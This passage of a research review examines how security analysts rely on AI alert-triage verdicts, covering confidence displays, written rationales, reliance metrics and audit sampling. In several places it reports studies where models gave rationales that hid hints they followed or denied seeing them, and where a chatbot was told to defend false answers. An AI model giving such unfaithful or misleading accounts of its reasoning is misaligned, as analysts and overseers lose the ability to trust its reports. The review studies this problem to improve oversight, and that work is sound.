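The best evidence that showing an aid's confidence can help people reject wrong advice comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that advised them on ice buildup. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The analysts in the Microsoft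 trial were more like the first group, since they knew how often each kind of verdict was right but not which individual verdicts were doubtful.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) had participants predict people's incomes with help from a model. Confidence scores helped participants match their trust to the model's reliability in each case, but did not make their decisions more accurate. People can see from a low score that the model may be wrong, but to make a better decision they need information the model lacks. A security analyst who sees "benign, 55%" can check more logs or call the user. The score is much less useful to an analyst who can only reread the same alert.

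In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about meal planning for diabetes. People answered alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support. The 18 people who saw confidence levels (the AI's and their own) became significantly more accurate, although their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The accuracy gain combines cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so it could have come from people accepting more good advice rather than rejecting more bad advice.

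In the same experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer 46% of the time. They apparently switched before the extra support appeared, so these switches are the problem that confidence levels would have to solve.

Inaccurate confidence scores can make decisions worse. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Jingshu Li and colleagues (2024) found that people relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one, and had difficulty noticing the miscalibration on their own. Telling them about it reduced over-reliance but also made them reject good advice. Security analysts would probably find it even harder to notice when an AI is overconfident that alerts are benign, because they seldom learn which closed alerts were attacks.

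Designers can also replace the number with words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues found that people read phrases such as "very likely" as less extreme than the panel intended, and disagreed widely about what they meant. Printing the number next to the phrase made their interpretations more consistent. This suggests that "high confidence" alone is a poor label in a SOC, because two analysts may understand it differently.

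An AI's wording can still change how people use its answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from what looked like an AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. These results fit the effect of definite wording that Tariq and colleagues found. Hedged wording can help only if the model hedges more when it is wrong, which GPT-5.6-sol, for one, rarely did.

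Colours and labels add another problem, because the designer has to choose where one category ends and the next begins. Chowdhury and Tanvir's proposed display labels an alert's uncertainty "high" near 50% and "low" below 35%. An alert with a 10% chance of being an attack would be labelled "low", even though it is just above the 9.1% threshold and the analyst should escalate it. A green badge on the same alert could be even more misleading.

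No published experiment seems to have compared how working security analysts respond to confidence shown as numbers, words or colours. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study that would test their three displays on 25 students and 15 practitioners. Participants would triage the same set of alerts with each display, without learning whether their decisions were right.

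## Written explanations and their effect on judgement

A written explanation, or rationale, can show an analyst what to check, while a low confidence score signals only that care is needed. In an example from *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), an AI called an alert malicious because of 286 failed logins by one user, which an analyst can confirm with a single search. But a rationale can also persuade an analyst who checks nothing, even when the verdict is wrong.

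### How a language model produces a rationale

A language model writes a rationale as it writes any text, one token at a time, so that each token fits the alert, the search results and the text so far. If the verdict comes first, the explanation can't have influenced it. If the explanation comes first, it may shape the verdict, but the model may also have been set to give that verdict before it wrote the explanation. Either way, nothing guarantees that the explanation includes the factors that determined the verdict.

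Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what determined the answer. They often test this by planting an influence on the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that left out the order. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases where models used a hint but denied having seen one.

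Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" text before the answer that users see. The models answered exam questions that came with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion. In 55% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint to a wrong answer, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32% of cases and neither did in 12%. Across models, the 55% rate ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. The 55% figure may be too high, because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can easily turn up by chance in a long text.

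One of Young's hints pointed to an answer the model had supposedly given before. In 72% of the cases where models followed this hint, the thinking text mentioned it but the visible answer didn't. A SOC ticket may contain a similar hint, such as a note that a colleague closed the same kind of alert yesterday. If the AI follows the note but writes a rationale about network traffic, the analyst may mistake the verdict for an independent second opinion.

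Some models' answers depend more on their written reasoning than others' do. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the written reasoning of 16 models to see whether the answer changed. For most models it rarely did, but for OpenAI's o4-mini it changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found reasoning models more faithful than other models. There seems to be no comparable test on security alerts.

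### How a rationale can be coherent and wrong

Even a faithful explanation, one that gives the AI's real reasons, can make a wrong verdict look justified. *PROVEX* (2025) describes a tool that explains an intrusion detector's alarms. When the detector flagged a harmless maintenance process, the tool correctly showed which events had triggered it, and so gave reasons to believe a false alarm. For an analyst deciding on one alert, it therefore matters more whether the stated facts are true and support the verdict than whether they were the AI's real reasons.

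An explanation can cite accurate facts that are poor evidence for its verdict. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) examined 19 false alarms, each raised by at least four of five language models. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence", although an administrator could easily give a routine job that name. The benchmark also rated the models' explanations, but only for attacks they had correctly identified. Average scores ranged from 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5, depending on the task, but they don't show how good an explanation for a wrong verdict looks.

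A model can also cite the right evidence and misread it. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave small open-weight models the outputs of four attack detectors, some of them falsified, along with an independent check based on the raw traffic. In one version of the system, the models adopted the falsified label 307 times. The check pointed to the correct label every time, yet 88% of the rationales cited it in support of the wrong one. The mention of an independent check would probably reassure an analyst, who would have to open the check to discover the contradiction.

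These models had at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones may misread the evidence less often. The errors almost disappeared when Zhang replaced the check's scores with a plain statement of which label the check supported, and had the models repeat that label before deciding.

The clarity of an explanation is a poor guide to the AI's accuracy. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) covers LogPrompt, a tool that explains log entries in ordinary language. Six experts rated its explanations between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5 for interpretability. But its F1 score for detecting anomalies, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.45.

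### A night-time transfer explained as a backup

Consider an invented alert. Shortly after 2 a.m., a file server sent 40 gigabytes over an encrypted connection to an outside address. The AI calls the alert benign and writes:

> The transfer happened during the nightly backup window. The destination belongs to a cloud storage provider the company uses. The connection was encrypted, as expected for a backup, and a search found no related alerts on the server.

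Every sentence could be true of a theft. Thieves also work at night and encrypt what they send, and anyone can rent storage from a large provider. To find out, the analyst would have to open other records:

| Reason given | Record to open | Sign of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Backup window | Job log of the backup software | No job matches the time and size of the transfer |
| Familiar provider | Web or cloud logs that identify the storage account | The account doesn't belong to the company |
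| Encrypted connection | Process records from the server | A general file-copying program opened the connection |
| No related alerts | The search that the AI ran | The search covered the wrong machine or the wrong hours |

A hypothetical example shows how little the rationale establishes. Suppose 1% of such alerts are thefts, and each of the first three features appears in 90% of backups and 60% of thefts, independently of the others. Together, the three features lower the chance of theft only from 1% to 0.3%. Now suppose the job log has a matching entry for 98% of backups and 2% of thefts. Finding an entry lowers the chance to about 1 in 16,000, while finding none raises it to 13%, above the 9.1% threshold for escalating when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Whether to escalate therefore depends largely on the job log, which the rationale doesn't mention.

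The fourth reason, an empty search, may be worthless. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent that searched step by step dismissed 99% of real attacks when its searches returned no records, compared with 30% when at least one search returned something. Across all five agent designs, investigations that found no records produced 1,148 benign verdicts, of which 211 (18%) were wrong. Attacks made up the same share of the whole sample, so a benign verdict after empty searches gave no evidence that the alert was harmless.

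Asking the model to double-check its own rationale does not replace opening the records. In two of the five designs, the agent reviewed its own decision. One review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. All five designs used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so newer models may do better.

### Whether explanations help people verify

Supporters argue that explanations let analysts verify a verdict, because a rationale, unlike a bare label, contains specific claims to check. Critics argue that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of reliability, and so agree with the verdict more often, whether it is right or wrong.

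The best experiment on this question comes from outside security. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults hard factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional language model, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both:

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
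|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Source links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and source links | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers at the outset because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as critics would expect. They still made people slightly more accurate overall, because agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and only 5 for wrong ones. Source links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what supporters hope explanations will do. But when an explanation accompanied the links, agreement with wrong answers was almost as high as with neither.

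People did catch some errors from the explanation alone. One wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

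*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) accounts for both patterns by proposing that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the AI's answer. Someone can compare two population figures in a few seconds, but Fok argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the AI gives.

An explanation helps an analyst mainly when it makes checking the verdict faster than redoing the work. Banstola and colleagues needed about 13 minutes to triage a ticket by hand. If the rationale for the night-time transfer linked to a matching entry in the job log, an analyst could perhaps confirm the verdict in two minutes. The four reasons above can persuade an analyst, but they save little time on their own, because the analyst still has to work out which records matter and find them, which is most of the investigation.

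By this standard, explanations should help less with benign verdicts. These often rest on the absence of anything suspicious, as in the Microsoft trial, and an analyst has to repeat the search to confirm that. A benign verdict is easier to check when the explanation includes a legitimate cause, such as a particular backup job.

Easy checks help only if people make them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked also took about twice as long per question, whether or not the model was right. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

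### What the security experiments found

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The first style was a confidence display, and the second was two or three sentences of prose. The third was a counterfactual explanation, which stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address weren't on a threat list. The fourth was a hybrid that showed a confidence bar, with prose that participants could open.

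| Style | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Prose | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

These differences rest on few judgements. With 24 people and four alerts per style, each percentage covers 96 answers. The hybrid therefore beat confidence alone by about 17 answers and the counterfactual by about four. The reported statistics also look too strong. If the alerts were equally hard and the answers independent, differences this large would give an F statistic (variation between styles relative to unexplained variation) of about 3, which is barely significant, but Rajhans reports 18.4. A value that high is possible if nearly everyone found the same alerts easy and the same ones hard, but the paper gives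 no results for individual alerts.

The study also doesn't settle the dispute between supporters and critics, because it doesn't report how people did when the AI's recommendation was wrong. The gains could have come entirely from accepting correct recommendations more often. Rajhans observed that novices sometimes accepted prose uncritically, but gives no figures. The paper's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust and rose from 54 for confidence alone to 78 for the hybrid. A higher score means better calibration only if more trust in the AI was warranted. At about 20 seconds per alert, participants had time to read an explanation but hardly any to check it against logs.

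*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether easier checking helps. It describes an assistant that selects which data about a network event an analyst should look at. The researchers trained the assistant on the choices of simulated analysts, whose F1 scores rose by 2.5% on one data set and 9% on another when they used it.

In a second experiment, 13 people, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system, classified alerts on a dashboard. The dashboard showed how strongly each piece of data counted for or against each type of event, but it didn't recommend a verdict. When participants saw all the data, they got 65% of alerts right and took 187 seconds per alert. When they saw only the data ContextBuddy selected, they got 87% right and took 142 seconds. Explanations were apparently available in both conditions, so the improvement probably came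 from having less irrelevant evidence to read.

The result is encouraging but rests on only 11 more correct answers out of 52, seven of them for harmless events that a classifier had mistaken for attacks. In a third condition, participants could switch between the selection and the full data, and accuracy dropped back to 65%. That condition always came last, so they may have been tired, but they also described it as having two versions of the AI that sometimes disagreed. Participants trusted the explanations slightly less with the selection than with the full data, even though they did much better with the selection, which is another reason not to judge explanations by trust scores.

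Selecting evidence carries its own risk, because if ContextBuddy leaves out the data that would expose an attack, the analyst has no reason to look for it.

Tariq and colleagues tested 58 non-experts. When participants had a language model's help, their precision on emails rose from 73% to 77% and their recall on network intrusions rose from 59% to 75%. Everyone in the intrusion task worked alone first, so some of the gain in recall may come from practice. In the email task, 98% of the model's answers pointed to specific parts of the message but only 79% were correct, so participants could hardly use the presence of cited evidence to judge whether to believe an answer.

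About half of the model's answers on emails were definite, as in "This is a phishing email", and the odds that a participant followed an answer were nearly five times as high when it was definite. The researchers didn't assign the wording at random, so part of the effect could reflect easier emails, for which the model gave more definite answers and participants were more confident.

Over both tasks, participants switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one 28 times, switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one eight times, and ignored right advice 14 times. Wrong advice was much rarer than right advice, so participants had fewer chances to over-rely, which may be why under-reliance looks like the more common error. One participant overruled the model when it labelled some traffic normal while listing features that looked suspicious. As with the Brazil question, the participant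 could see the contradiction without looking anything up.

### Citations and links to evidence

Research in 2026 has mostly tested whether the evidence an AI cites is real, which a program can partly check. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) audited language models that used logs to reconstruct what an AI agent had done in a simulated bank. Across 64 cases, the audit checked whether a cited item appeared in the records, whether it was there early enough to count, and whether the recorded identifiers connected it to the finding. According to the paper, passing these checks doesn't prove that the agent relied on the cited record. The study involved no human investigators.

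Such an audit would catch a backup window that the AI had invented, but it would pass the rationale for the night-time transfer because every statement in it was accurate. Links also do little to reveal omissions, because a missing detail has no link to follow. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites earlier work which found that incident summaries written entirely by language models often leave out key details and add factual errors. An analyst can discover the added errors by following the links.

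The content behind a link also matters. Zhang recommends withholding summaries derived from the tools' own outputs, because they look like independent evidence and the models deferred to them. People could easily do the same if a link in the AI's report opens another AI's summary of the logs.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether links to raw evidence help working analysts reject wrong verdicts. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 83% to 77%. The effect might be smaller in a SOC, because those links mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, whereas a log entry usually needs interpreting and an attacker may have written part of it.

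## Measuring whether reliance matches accuracy

A SOC can easily count how often its analysts agree with the AI, and vendors offer high agreement as proof of quality. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) reported that its triage tool agreed with its own experts' decisions more than 98% of the time, "demonstrating its accuracy". But if 1% of alerts were attacks, a tool that called everything benign would agree with perfect analysts 99% of the time while missing every attack. CrowdStrike also trained the tool on millions of past triage decisions, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

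Agreement means even less when analysts see the verdict before they decide, because they may agree only because they saw it.

### Two teams with the same agreement rate

Suppose two teams review the same 400 test alerts, of which 100 are attacks. The AI is right about 350 of them and wrong about 50. Each team accepts 360 verdicts, for an agreement rate of 90%, and overrules 40:

| Alert and AI verdict | Alerts | Overruled by Team A | Overruled by Team B |
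|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, called malicious | 80 | 3 | 16 |
| Attack, called benign | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless, called malicious | 30 | 18 | 22 |
| Harmless, called benign | 270 | 9 | 1 |

Team A catches 87 attacks and Team B catches 65. Team B would have caught 80 by approving every AI verdict unread, because it doubts the AI's alarms and believes its all-clears. This shortfall is also not visible in overall accuracy. Team B judges 89% of the alerts correctly, compared with 87.5% for the AI, because it dismisses more false alarms than real attacks.

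A perfect team would agree with the AI 87.5% of the time, because that is how often the AI is right. A manager therefore can't assume that a rise or fall in the agreement rate is an improvement.

### Scoring decisions against the right answer

Better measures compare each decision with the truth, and some also need the judgement the analyst made before seeing the AI's verdict. Suppose both teams had first judged the 400 alerts alone, each catching 75 attacks and raising 30 false alarms, with errors unrelated to the AI's. Each team would then have disagreed with the AI on 89 alerts. The AI would have been right on 47 of those and the team on 42.

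| Measure | Calculation | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Wrong verdicts accepted / all wrong verdicts | 22/50 = 44% | 27/50 = 54% |
| Over-reliance on benign verdicts | The same, for benign verdicts only | 10/20 = 50% | 19/20 = 95% |
| Under-reliance | Right verdicts rejected / all right verdicts | 12/350 = 3% | 17/350 = 5% |
| Under-reliance on malicious verdicts | The same, for malicious verdicts only | 3/80 = 4% | 16/80 = 20% |
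| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 49/89 = 55% | 49/89 = 55% |
| Relative AI reliance | Changes to a right verdict / cases where only the AI was right at first | 35/47 = 74% | 30/47 = 64% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept / cases where only the team was right at first | 28/42 = 67% | 23/42 = 55% |
| d′ with the AI | z(recall) − z(false positive rate) | 2.6 | 2.3 |
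| Criterion with the AI | −z(false positive rate) | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Here z converts a rate to its position on the standard bell curve. Without the AI, both teams have a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of 1.3.

The pooled over-reliance rates, 44% and 54%, make the teams look similar. Team B's problem becomes obvious only when benign and malicious verdicts are reported separately, so a SOC should always do this.

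Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer shows how much they rely on it, but not whether they should. Many of the experiments instead used relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right.

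*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the restriction exists because nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's. In the example, the team and the AI both start out wrong on eight alerts. The over-reliance rate counts those eight, even though the AI didn't cause the team's mistakes. The relative measures leave them out. A SOC needs both kinds of measure because a missed attack does the same damage whether or not the AI caused the mistake.

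Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer may also change how much they rely on it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. By contrast, in the Microsoft trial, where analysts saw the AI's verdict first, 46% missed the attack that it labelled benign. The tasks and people differ too much for a direct comparison, but someone who has committed to an answer is probably harder to sway. A test that starts with an unaided judgement could therefore underestimate over-reliance in a SOC that shows analysts the verdict first.

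Microsoft avoided this problem by randomly assigning some analysts to work without verdicts. That design can't show who changed their mind, but it lets researchers compare d′ and criterion with and without the AI. In the example, Team B's d′ rises from 2.0 to 2.3, so the AI helps the team tell attacks from harmless alerts. The team's recall still falls from 75% to 65%, because its criterion rises from 1.3 to 1.9.

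Small tests need a correction. If an analyst catches all five attacks in a test, the formula gives an infinite d′. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who design tests of how well job candidates work with AI, recommend adding one half to the number caught and one to the number of attacks. Five out of five then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. The false positive rate gets the same correction. (They measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so their values are lower than these by half of d′.)

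Even the ideal analyst accepts some wrong AI verdicts, so the target rate for accepting them shouldn't be zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as siding with the AI in more disagreements than a rational decision-maker would. It divides the loss from bad decisions into a part caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and a part caused by following it in the wrong cases. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Team A's errors are as harmful as 151 false alarms and Team B's are as harmful as 359. Both teams side with the AI in 55% of disagreements, so the whole difference comes from which verdicts they accept. Telling Team B to trust the AI more, or less, wouldn't address that difference.

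These measures treat a verdict as something an analyst either accepts or rejects. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can rely on parts of a language model's answer and reject others. An analyst might accept an agent's conclusion that a laptop is infected but not its claim that no other machine is. For full reports, it makes sense to score the verdict, the main factual claims and the recommended action separately.

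### Wrong verdicts that the records count as right

These measures require knowing the correct verdict, which a SOC rarely learns for alerts it has closed. If the AI wrongly labels an alert benign and the analyst approves the label, the records show that they agreed and show no error.

In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, the AI caught 90 attacks and labeled another ten benign. Suppose analysts confirm all 90. If they also catch eight of the ten it missed, the records list 98 attacks, and the AI's measured recall is 92%. If they approve all ten wrong verdicts, the records list only 90 attacks, and its measured recall is 100%. Less careful checking therefore makes the AI look better, which may lead a manager to decide that analysts can check even less.

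The same records can become training data. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026), two of whom work at the Chinese internet company Baidu, describe a triage agent that learns from analysts' daily decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts. The agent was tested on alerts from a large company's SOC. Before deployment, its rules must catch every threat in a set of past alerts, but the analysts' own decisions determine which alerts count as threats. If an analyst dismissed a real attack, the agent is scored as correct only if it dismisses the attack too.

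Chen, Long and Wang acknowledge that these labels reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk. On later alerts, the agent kept its perfect recall in three of four scenarios, but some of the tests were small. One scenario had only five threats, and catching all five is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%.

*CORTEX* (2025) mentions another tool that learns from analysts, imitating their actions to close benign alerts automatically. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* found no formal, auditable way to feed outcomes back into such tools without the risk that they gradually suppress too many alerts or develop blind spots that attackers control.

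A SOC can learn the correct verdict for some closed alerts by tracing each confirmed breach back to them. This takes little work and is worth doing, but it finds only the missed threats that later came to light some other way. To estimate how many others were missed, someone has to reopen closed alerts.

### What a random audit can detect

In a random audit, someone re-investigates a sample of closed alerts. If a share r of all closed alerts are attacks, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − r)ⁿ. At r = 0.1%, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no attacks.

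Finding none still limits how common attacks can be. With 95% confidence, the rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n:

| Closed alerts audited | Chance of finding no attack if the rate is 0.1% | Highest plausible rate after finding none | Hours of work at 13 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% | 22 |
| 300 | 74% | 1% | 65 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% | 217 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 650 |

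If an audit of 300 alerts that the AI called benign finds no attacks, one per cent of all 9,415 such alerts could still be attacks. The AI would then have missed 94 attacks, and if it had caught 90, its recall would be 49%.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every attack they see. If they catch only a share of them, the limit becomes 3 / (n × share). If auditors saw the AI's verdict and missed attacks as often as Microsoft's analysts did, a clean sample of 300 would only bring the limit down to about 1.9%. Auditors should therefore work without seeing the verdict or the rationale.

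Published audit routines would often miss errors this rare. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, says Intezer's analysts review a random 5% of all alerts its system processes. In the earlier queue, a 5% sample would have a 60% chance of missing all ten wrongly dismissed attacks. Pooling six such samples would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongly dismissed attack, but the SOC can pool them only if the AI and the mix of alerts stay the same.

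Some SOCs check the quality of their work with inspection methods from manufacturing. Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* applies ISO 2859-1, a standard whose tables give the sample size for a batch and the number of defects at which the batch fails. Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, describes a similar system at the Swiss security company InfoGuard, which groups comparable incidents into batches and sorts errors into three classes. Missed serious incidents are in the worst class, which has the lowest tolerance, so they aren't lost among minor paperwork errors.

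Bortoluzzi's scheme makes inspection stricter when batches fail often and lighter after a run of good ones. This works well for common faults, such as poorly documented decisions, but a run of good batches is weak evidence that no attacks are being missed. If missed attacks made up 0.1% of each batch, five samples of 300 in a row would all be clean 22% of the time, and lighter inspection would then make the next miss even harder to find.

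An audit should also specify whether it counts alerts or attacks, since one attack can set off many alerts. In Canale's simulation, a language model closed 36% to 53% of the alerts that showed it an attack. The share was lower when counted by attack (the 31% to 44% given earlier), because some attacks had other alerts that stayed open. A random sample of alerts also over-represents attacks that set off many alerts.

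### Checking risky alerts more often

An audit finds more missed attacks if it concentrates on the alerts most likely to contain them. InfoGuard selects cases at random each week but samples critical ones much more often.

Suppose a fifth of the 9,415 alerts that the AI called benign involve important machines or unusual logins, and this fifth contains eight of the ten missed attacks. If auditors take 240 of their 300 alerts from this fifth, they have a 67% chance of finding at least one missed attack, compared with 28% for a simple random sample of 300.

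The raw result is biased, though, because on average about 0.35% of the audited alerts would be attacks, more than three times the true rate. To correct this, auditors weight each audited alert by the number of alerts it represents, which is about eight in the risky group and about 126 elsewhere. A single attack found among the ordinary alerts would therefore raise the estimate by about 126 attacks. Finding none would not pin down the rate either, because a sample of 60 with no attacks is compatible with attack rates of up to 5%.

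How the SOC defines risk matters even more. If it rates risk by the AI's confidence, auditors will rarely see attacks that the AI confidently labeled benign. Rating risk by the importance of the machine avoids this problem but can miss an intruder who starts on an unimportant laptop. Every closed alert should have some known chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for alerts that auditors never sample.

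### Review time and evidence opened

Audits are slow, so a manager might prefer to watch how analysts work. The most detailed evidence on behavioural signs of over-reliance comes from outside security. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks with help from a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to give plausible false information. Participants ranked survival equipment (both with and without the chatbot), summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, and measured over-reliance by how much the false information affected the final answers.

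The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Of 154 groups, 18 were clearly associated with high or low over-reliance. In the trip-planning task, people who over-relied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who relied less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. People who relied less also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. In a SOC, the nearest equivalent to copying whole paragraphs is probably pasting the AI's rationale into a ticket unchanged, and the nearest equivalent to reading the task first is probably opening the alert before the AI's verdict.

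People who hesitate over an AI's answer and question it can still rely on it too much. In the ranking task, nine people paused for a long time and then typed and revised questions to the chatbot, yet their group had high over-reliance. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but asked the chatbot that had made the error about it. One participant wrote that after they discussed the disagreement, "it convinced me." The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its false answers, which probably made this more common. An analyst who questions an AI agent about its own report could similarly leave a long log of questions without consulting any independent evidence.

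These are correlations, and time pressure, low motivation or lack of knowledge could explain both the behaviour and the errors. Each person also had only one over-reliance score per task, which was applied to every part of that task, so the study can't identify when someone accepted a false claim. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. None of the tasks had serious consequences or involved reviewing a queue in which nearly every verdict is right.

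Review time is a poor measure on its own. An analyst who recognises a contractor's scanner can correctly close an alert in seconds, while a confused analyst can spend ten minutes and get it wrong. Peh and colleagues leave time out of their scores because someone who sends the AI's output unread will always be the fastest. A minimum review time would not help either, because analysts could meet it by leaving the alert open.

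The number of records an analyst opens is more informative, mainly when it is zero. An analyst who approves a benign verdict within three seconds and opens no records almost certainly didn't check it. The approval may still have been correct, and even sensible if a miss wouldn't do much harm. Opening a record is much weaker evidence that the analyst checked the verdict properly. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on source links, people who clicked on a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when the model was wrong.

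Peh and colleagues test understanding more directly by switching off the AI after a candidate submits work and asking short questions about the work. An answer counts as right if it accurately describes the submission, even if the submission is wrong, so the test separates candidates who made a mistake from those who don't know what they submitted. A SOC could pick an alert that an analyst closed that morning and ask which record ruled out an attack. An analyst who can't answer probably didn't check, but a correct answer may only show that the analyst remembered the AI's rationale.

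A SOC can test whether any of these signals predicts its own analysts' mistakes by comparing the signals with results on alerts whose answers it knows, such as planted attacks. If analysts who open no records miss far more of those attacks than analysts who do, the SOC has good reason to first audit other alerts that were closed without opening records.

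## Deciding which alerts the AI closes and which people review

Any SOC that uses AI verdicts has a policy, written or not, on which alerts a person still opens. People might review every alert alongside the AI's advice, or only the alerts it flags. The AI might close an alert only when its confidence is high enough, and people might check a sample of the alerts it closes. The Microsoft phishing trial allows a rough comparison of these policies because it measured how often analysts caught attacks the agent had labeled malicious and attacks it had labeled benign.

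### The policies compared on 500 emails

At the trial's proportions, 500 reported emails would include 100 attacks, and the AI would flag 80 of those attacks along with 20 harmless emails. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts caught 88% of the attacks it flagged, so reviewing only flagged emails would catch about 70 attacks (0.88 × 80). They caught 54% of the attacks it labeled benign, so reviewing the rest would add about 11 (0.54 × 20), for a total of 81. Analysts working without the AI caught 82% of the attacks it flagged and 83% of those it labeled benign, or about 82 of the 100.

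| Policy | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 400 harmless emails | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| People review only flagged mail | 70 | 11 | 5.5 |
| People review flagged mail and a random quarter of the rest | 73 | 24 | 8.3 |
| People review flagged mail and the least certain quarter of the rest | 79 | 23 | 8.3 |
| People review everything, with verdicts | 81 | 64 | 16.8 |
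| People review everything, without AI | 82 | 143 | 19.0 |

The hours come from the groups' total times and, for flagged mail, from the 3.3 minutes per email that the paper's productivity ratio implies. The trial had no confidence scores, so the "least certain quarter" row depends on the assumption that 16 of the AI's 20 misses fall in that quarter.

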